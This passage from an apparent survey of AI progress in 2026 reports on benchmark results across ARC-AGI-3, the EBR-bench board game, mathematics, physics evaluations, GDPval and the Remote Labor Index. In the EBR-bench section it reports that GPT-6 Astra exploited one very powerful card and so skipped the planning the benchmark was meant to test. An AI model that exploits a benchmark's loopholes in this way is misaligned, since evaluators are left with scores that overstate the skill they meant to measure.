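| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.40% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 35.00% |
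| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% |

In the spring, models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Claude Opus 4.7 playing a game called cd82. By its sixth action, Opus had identified that one key rotated the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout. In a third game, Opus finished the first level with a false theory of what clicking did, then applied that theory to the second level and got stuck.

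GPT-5.6 Sol was the first leading model confirmed by ARC Prize to have finished a whole game. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes ARC Prize's finding that Sol almost always identified a game's main rules but could not build long plans from them. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. It wrote out the rules in algebraic form, and Astra wrote notes in a similar shorthand that recorded each object's position, the controls and the next moves in very few characters.

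Many smaller models still fail almost completely. In October, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Skill at the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on version 1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on version 2. But on version 3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling scored 2.55%.

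Some of this difference could come from the test software, or harness, because the choice of harness can change a score a great deal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that version 3 scores come from either of two harnesses, but the list of results does not show which one each model used.

### Action efficiency and the human baseline

A version 3 score reflects how many actions a system takes as well as how many levels it finishes. For each completed level, the score is

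(h ÷ a)², where the ratio h ÷ a counts as at most 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for the level. ARC Prize normally ends an attempt at five times the human baseline. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions. Later levels have more weight, and a system must complete every level to earn full marks for a game.

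ARC Prize set the baseline by paying members of the public in San Francisco to play, with ten people trying each game. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, so h describes a typical successful player, who is better than a typical person. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people finished each game. Most individuals would not have finished them all. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

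ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. On this measure, Astra learns a new game with less experience than a successful human player. But the run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

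The scoring rule could make steady progress look sudden. A model that understands a level but needs eight times as many actions as people do would run out of actions and score zero. If each new release halved the number of actions, the next three scores would be 6%, 25% and 100%, which is close to the actual scores from July to September. Small gains in reliability also compound, because players must finish one level to reach the next. In a five-level game, a player with human efficiency would average about 12% with a 50% chance of passing each level, and 69% with a 90% chance.

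The efficiency part of this explanation doesn't fit ARC Prize's observation that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works. Scores rose mainly because models worked out more games, not because they gradually wasted fewer moves. The requirement to pass levels in order probably did exaggerate the rise.

### Why Astra has two scores

At first, ARC Prize would report official scores only for models run with a very simple harness (the software around the model), because a well-designed harness can contain much of the solution. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built using three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The researchers had found a strategy that worked well for some of the games but did not make the model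 better at unfamiliar ones.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI described a serious weakness in the simple harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its moves and some short notes, but it had to interpret the game again on each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

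OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, **compaction**, summarizes old material when the record gets too long. With them on, Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. Software that kept deleting Sol's plans probably caused some of the failure that ARC Prize had reported three weeks earlier, when it concluded that Sol was poor at turning its discoveries into plans.

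Chollet accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The **Standard harness** is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The **Provider Adapter harness** uses the developer's own system for keeping reasoning and summarizing long conversations.

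Astra's results in the two harnesses were as follows, at each level of reasoning effort that a user can select:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
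| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were measured at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, they are 62.7% and 98.6%. OpenAI publishes the best score at any effort level, and two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) say that companies raise their scores by rerunning tests under different conditions. Choosing the best effort level made little difference here, because every result in the Provider Adapter harness was above 96%.

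Astra did well in that harness even with reasoning effort set to "none", when it presumably had little or no private reasoning to preserve. The gain of more than 60 points at that setting must therefore come largely from how the harness handles the rest of the conversation. Astra seems to need very little reasoning before each move when it has a good record of what has happened, and extra reasoning only partly makes up for the lack of one.

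The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do as OpenAI sells it. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions, and it also shows how well Astra can decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too, where Astra was still 37.3 percentage points short of 100%.

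### Better learning, better memory or practice

The harness contributed substantially to Astra's score, but the change of model contributed more, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right. In the simple harness, OpenAI's previous model, Sol, scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. In the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% there, according to a Hacker News post by intenex, which makes the gain about 70 points. Switching from the simple harness to the one that preserves reasoning adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

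Practice on similar games is much harder to rule out. Chollet wrote in February 2026 that scores on version 3 would rise quickly if the large companies targeted it as they had targeted version 2. The hidden games are unlike the 25 public ones, so training on the public set would help less than it did with the grid puzzles. But a company could generate thousands of new games that come without instructions and reward a model for exploring them well. OpenAI says in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, that its harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement doesn't cover the training data.

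The best evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of version 3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 led every earlier model by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it only tied with two of them and improved far less on Opus 4.8. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common rules before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on similar games.

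Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. If Opus 5 is typical, scores on ARC-AGI-3 exaggerated a real improvement. But we can't tell from the Witness results how OpenAI trained Astra.

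Astra's results on other benchmarks are mixed. The day after its launch, Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra* that it had scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on a set of scientific command-line tasks but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on a set of life-science questions. Astra may have improved mainly at long tasks in which it has to act, observe and adjust. That would help explain the mixed results, since many standard tests contain few such tasks.

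ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, and progress toward generalization, but does not claim that it is AGI. When ARC Prize launched version 3, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small world, which most real work lacks.

In February, Chollet expected leading models to saturate version 3 in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that people who based their opinions on earlier models would be surprised.

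In 2024 Chollet proposed that we will know AGI has arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Neither is easy for ordinary humans. This may be an early hint that short, self-contained puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard are running out, although tasks that take people days to learn could still reveal a gap between humans and AI.

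### A board game that takes many attempts to learn

Epoch AI's EBR-bench comes closer to such a task. A model plays Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game, ten times in a row. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. The model has the rulebook and can keep notes, but it has to discover the objectives itself. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, whereas most ARC games take people only a few minutes.

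The first results were poor. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Epoch AI found no sign that models improved over as many as 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones because they started out better, not because they learned during the test. An expert scored 20.

Practice helped so little because the models kept making the same mistakes. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and did not improve with practice. They also kept building similar decks, although the strongest deck can score about twice as high as the weakest. When Epoch AI gave the models an expert's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI concluded that AI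 systems were still "fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning they did badly on tasks unlike those they had trained on.

Scores rose sharply with Astra here too. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that it got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player in Epoch AI's study had also used. Earlier models had played the card without exploiting it, so the discovery was an achievement, but it let Astra skip most of the planning that the benchmark is supposed to test. Epoch AI then banned the card. Even without it, the best models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The human comparison is based on only 13 people who stayed to the end.

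A high score can still come from skill a model had before its first game. To isolate learning, Epoch AI compares a model's result when allowed ten playthroughs with its result when allowed only two. In July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setup, and other leading models completed two or three more. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, thought the note-taking arrangements prevented models from showing all they could learn, and Epoch AI accepts that the results are probably not an upper limit.

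These gains are some of the best evidence that models have become better at learning within a task, because the game is obscure and has little in common with ARC's puzzles. But they are much smaller than the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Astra could work out an ARC game in fewer actions than a successful human player, but on this game, which rewards many hours of practice, most leading models completed only two or three more of the 21 objectives after eight extra playthroughs.

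## Mathematics: from olympiad medals to open problems

Both specialized and general AI systems have been tested on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and each proof earns up to seven points. Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 with software built for mathematics. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026, AI systems began to settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

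### DeepMind's silver-level systems

AlphaProof, the main system DeepMind used in 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The equivalent of a board position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a line of Lean that simplifies, splits or settles one of them. AlphaProof searched for a series of moves that left nothing to prove, and training then made it more likely to choose those moves. Because Lean accepts only valid steps, AlphaProof could practice on millions of problems without people checking its proofs. For each hard contest problem, it also generated many variants and trained on them before trying the original again.

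A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a separate program derived everything that followed from the enlarged diagram.

Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved either of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

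AlphaProof worked under much easier conditions than a student does. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and it spent up to three days on a single problem. It was also a narrow system that could only write Lean.

### Gold with language models

In July 2025 both companies used language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs:

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | OpenAI's experimental model | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think |
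|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Score, out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Cutoff for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Formal language, translated by hand | English | English |
| Time | Up to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Graders | Two mathematicians | Three former IMO medalists | The contest's own graders |

The method changed much more in 2025 than the olympiad score, which rose by only seven points, or one more problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a core team of three at OpenAI spent two months on the final push and relied on reinforcement learning methods intended to improve reasoning in many fields. One of the three, Sheryl Hsu, told Scientific American that they had also increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with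 surprising gains. On the sixth and hardest problem, the model returned a statement that it had no solution. DeepMind's model was a little less general, because DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems.

Forecasters had thought an AI gold medal by 2025 unlikely. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, put it at 16% or higher. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament the same year, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave it 2.3% and subject experts 8.6%. These odds were out of date once DeepMind had come within a point of gold in 2024. Even so, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that few mathematicians expected the programs to get that good that quickly. It also pointed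 out that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

### FrontierMath runs out

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard questions, was meant to remain difficult for longer. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions with definite answers that a program can check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the current version, usually rounded to 98%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of wrong answers fell from 17% to 2.4%, about a sevenfold reduction.

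At that level the test can hardly distinguish a better model from Astra. Another weakness is that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath's data when it announced o3's score. Epoch AI has since made *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that nobody had solved when it chose them. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half of their places. Finding such a grid is very hard, but a program can check one almost instantly.

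Testing models on open problems largely avoids contamination, because a model can't have memorized a proof that doesn't exist yet, though it may have memorized the methods and partial results that lead up to one.

### The results of 2026

In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which an early version of Astra had produced. Each advance concerned a problem whose main result had not improved for at least ten years. In September, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 88 hours, as Hutchison (2026) recounts in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*. They proved that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that preceded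 the proof and asks what counts as an AI discovery.

A smaller result that came with Astra's launch is easier to measure. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and for more than a decade nobody could lower that number. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann then lowered it to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. At the pace of the previous dozen years, about half a unit a year, the drop from 240 to 186 would have taken roughly a century. But the first such bound, proved in 2013, was 70 million, and mathematicians reduced it to 246 within about a year. Astra's step therefore looks enormous if the trend is measured from 2014, but ordinary if it is measured from 2013.

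On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give some useful proportions:

- The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got somewhere with 9% of them.
- It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.
- 42% came with a complete Lean proof.
- Only 21% were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs.

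On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The problems covered most areas of mathematics, and nobody had built a separate system for each area.

Mathematicians disagree more about the originality of these proofs than about their difficulty. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized an unusual trick from his own papers in two solutions to very different problems, and called both "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues quote another commenter who saw "nothing much" original in the most famous proof of the batch. These reactions are compatible if the model's strength is applying known ideas in unexpected places.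 This is still a kind of transfer, and a much wider one than Gato achieved between its games.

### What the local smoothing conjecture asks

When a large hoop drops flat onto a pond, one ripple runs outward and another runs inward. The inner ripple grows taller as its circle shrinks, reaches a sharp peak at the center for only a moment, and then spreads out again.

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that something similar is true of every wave, however it starts. Under this **local smoothing conjecture**, a wave may focus extremely strongly at the worst moment but focuses far less at a typical moment (Yang Liang, 2026, on the Chinese news site DoNews).

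The difficulty is that a wave can be broken down into many thin beams that travel in different directions. To keep the wave focused, the beams would have to overlap heavily for a long time. Whether they can is related to an old puzzle about how little space a needle needs if it must be able to point in every direction. A set that contains the needle in every direction can have zero volume, but the **Kakeya conjecture** says that it can't be too thin in another sense. If one covers the set with small cubes in three-dimensional space and then halves their width, the number of cubes needed should grow about eightfold, as it would for a solid ball, rather than fourfold, as it would for a flat sheet.

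Mathematicians had made progress one dimension at a time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing for waves on a flat surface in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The main new ingredient was an auxiliary equation the model constructed. OpenAI had the proof formalized in Lean a day later.

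OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced this proof and two others. One of the others disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true.

The other was a construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. Physicists have used this theory for decades to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent theory until OpenAI's model did. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, was still open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also complained in *Proof by OpenAI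 of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof.

### DeepMind's general and specialized agents

Google DeepMind's main result of the year, from a system called AlphaProof Nexus, is less famous but is better evidence on whether specialized software is still necessary. A language model writes proofs in Lean, reads the error messages and tries again. The full version also coordinates several agents and can use AlphaProof. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that the system solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for more than 50 years. It also proved or disproved 44 of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences.

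DeepMind then tried the simplest version, little more than a commercial language model with access to Lean. It solved the same nine Erdős problems but needed more computing for the harder ones. On those problems, the specialized parts reduced the computing needed but did not extend what the system could prove. Two years earlier, DeepMind had needed AlphaProof to reach the silver-medal standard.

In December, DeepMind's Gemini 4 agents, with the mathematician Carlo Pagano as co-author, proved part of a 1984 prediction by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra. The prediction concerns number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number to the ordinary fractions. In such a system, numbers can sometimes be factored into primes in more than one way, and a finite group measures how far unique factorization fails. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the part of this group associated with the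 number 5 has an average size of exactly 2. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes the two papers, which total 261 pages.

The year's most celebrated proof, that of the Riemann hypothesis, came from outside both companies. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published it on November 20 after developing it with Claude for about 41 days, according to Hutchison. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how irregularly the primes are spread out. It limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. Before October, nobody could prove a limit of the form x^a for any a below 1. OpenAI's October release included a proof with an exponent a little over 7/8, and the Riemann hypothesis lowers the exponent to just over 1/2. For x = 10^16, ignoring smaller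 factors, the two limits are about 10^14 and 10^8. Counting only full solutions would miss the progress in October and make the November proof look like a sudden breakthrough.

### Counting solved problems

These examples are all famous successes, so they can't show by themselves how much faster mathematics is moving. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many were resolved each year. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. djbinder found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of recent human ones.

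By AI Impacts' method, this is a substantial discontinuity. At the earlier rate, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, well beyond the ten-year threshold. The count has several limits, however:

- The number of mentions measures how well known a problem is, which is only loosely related to its difficulty or importance.
- Problems can fall together. Local smoothing implies both the Kakeya conjecture and another famous one, Stein's restriction conjecture, so one proof could count three times.
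- A partial result counts for nothing, so a model that had steadily improved for years would seem to arrive all at once.
- The pace depends on effort as well as ability. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems in a single project, which no human team could do.

The first three limits raise more doubt about how large the jump was than about whether it happened. The fourth matters more for a forecast, because the pace could drop once the models have tried every well-known problem. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected AI to solve 99% of current questions by the end of the year. That now looks far too high, because two-thirds of djbinder's list remained open in December.

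METR had attempted a broader count before most of these results. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published on August 14, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in public records of discoveries. They thought that mathematics had probably sped up but called the evidence weak. On five standard lists of open problems, they found three that AI had helped to solve or partly solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude had disproved in three or more dimensions. New combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure their quality. Erdős problems were also being solved faster, although the dates of older solutions are unreliable.

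Their data illustrate how quickly such a study can go out of date. METR called the Millennium Prize problems too sparse to show a trend, since mathematicians had solved only one in 26 years. AI systems solved two more problems and half of another within the next 14 weeks.

METR's other records are better evidence of how general the progress is. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply, with 36 for the data-transfer program cURL in the first half of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic improvement. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, and nobody had used AI to improve the best proven limit on how fast computers can multiply very large matrices.

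This is puzzling, because a computer can check these improvements too, and developers can most easily train a model on checkable problems. Cunningham and Rush suggest that companies spend more on some kinds of search than on others, that some tasks are harder for language models, and that laboratories keep useful algorithms secret. Such secrecy could hide a real acceleration. If some tasks are harder for the models, their ability to make discoveries was quite uneven even within closely related technical fields.

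### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physics is a good test of whether mathematical skill carries over to a neighboring field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists, each with an answer that is hard to guess and easy to check. Most would take a world expert a day or less. One problem requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed because it used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

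Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 34, and the open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 got 27 and 21. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Astra's score seemed lower at first because several of its answers did not match the official solutions. The specialists then found and corrected subtle mistakes in their own work, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. Its one remaining failure was a problem that no model solved, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

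This makes it harder to measure a stronger model. If four of the 50 official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 92%, and a weaker one that made the same mistakes as the specialists would seem better. Rechecking every disagreement helps, but it can't reveal an error that the model and the specialist share. Other physics tests have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) states in its full title that expert regrading "reveals broken evaluations" and that the leading benchmarks are nearly saturated.

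Lean avoids part of this difficulty because it needs no answer key. It guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people only have to check that the statement expresses the question they meant to ask. For OpenAI's October result on the Riemann zeta function, they had to read nine lines instead of a 199-page paper. No equivalent exists for most physics calculations, let alone for a legal opinion or a medical plan. Even in mathematics, a Lean check doesn't show whether a result is interesting or why it is true. OpenAI describes its October 26 manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked specialists to organize groups to understand them.

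Astra's physics score also depends heavily on knowledge. Without internet access, it still solved 46 problems, including some that need detailed formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of that literature. Chollet's definition of intelligence discounts skill that comes from prior knowledge, so by that definition the result is weaker evidence of intelligence, though it is just as useful to a physicist who needs the calculation done.

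Chandra and colleagues also ask why AI agents that calculate so well had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics on their own. They answer that calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking and found a form of it that can be solved. In their experience, current agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on dull details. The researchers present this as an impression they can't quantify. But it fits OpenAI's October release, in which the model worked on well-known problems that people had already posed.

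Astra improved only a little on Sol in some other sciences, as it did on the life-science questions. OpenAI reports that scores rose from 47.4% to 49.3% on an internal medicinal chemistry test and from 32.3% to 37.1% on a genetics benchmark. Mathematical AI now uses far more general methods and can solve a far wider range of problems, but much of the newest improvement is still concentrated in mathematics and a few other technical fields.

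## Paid work as a test of general ability

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, so tasks that employers and clients pay for are a more direct test than proving theorems, which very few people do for a living. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 were designed to measure performance on paid work, and their first results differed widely. On GDPval, the best model did at least as well as a professional in almost half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) completed 2.5% of the projects.

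### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI chose occupations using wage statistics rather than what models could already do. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were computer work. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

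Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

OpenAI scores models on 220 of these tasks. Another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the human's and the model's work, which are unlabeled. A comparison takes over an hour. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

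A score around 50% means rough parity with the experts, because two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half of their comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest in 2025, with 47.6%. It did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly since GPT-4o, but the study included only four of them, too few to show whether reasoning training had caused a jump.

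Better instructions were enough to close part of the remaining gap, raising GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. More than half of the model's PDF files had contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work thoroughly. OpenAI later reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

Taken literally, the 83% score would mean that GPT-5.4 matches or beats people on most of the work in these occupations. But Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written when GPT-5.4 was current, considered OpenAI's definition clearly unmet because employers would not yet prefer an AI system to a person for almost any job. The score is compatible with Todd's view because a job is more than a series of well-specified tasks. GDPval requests include the full context, and the model cannot ask questions. Models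 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context.

### The Remote Labor Index: projects a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole freelance projects. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

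The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as completed if most of them think the agent satisfied the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept the result.

In October 2025 almost every project failed, often for basic reasons. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for charts. Manus, the best agent, completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value ($1,720 out of nearly $144,000), so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects.

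Scores have risen steeply since then. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.8% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.7% |
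| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 41.3% |

The best score rose by 25 percentage points between July and November, nearly twice as much as in the previous eight months. The pace changed much less when measured by the best agent's odds of success, which doubled about every three months before July and a little faster afterward. On that scale, the index shows very fast growth throughout, with no single breakthrough.

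Better models are only part of the explanation, because the harness changed too. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for repairs until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other models $50. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 4.17% with an earlier setup, and the published scores don't show how it would have done with the new one. Fable 5's test stopped after 218 projects because of US export controls, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

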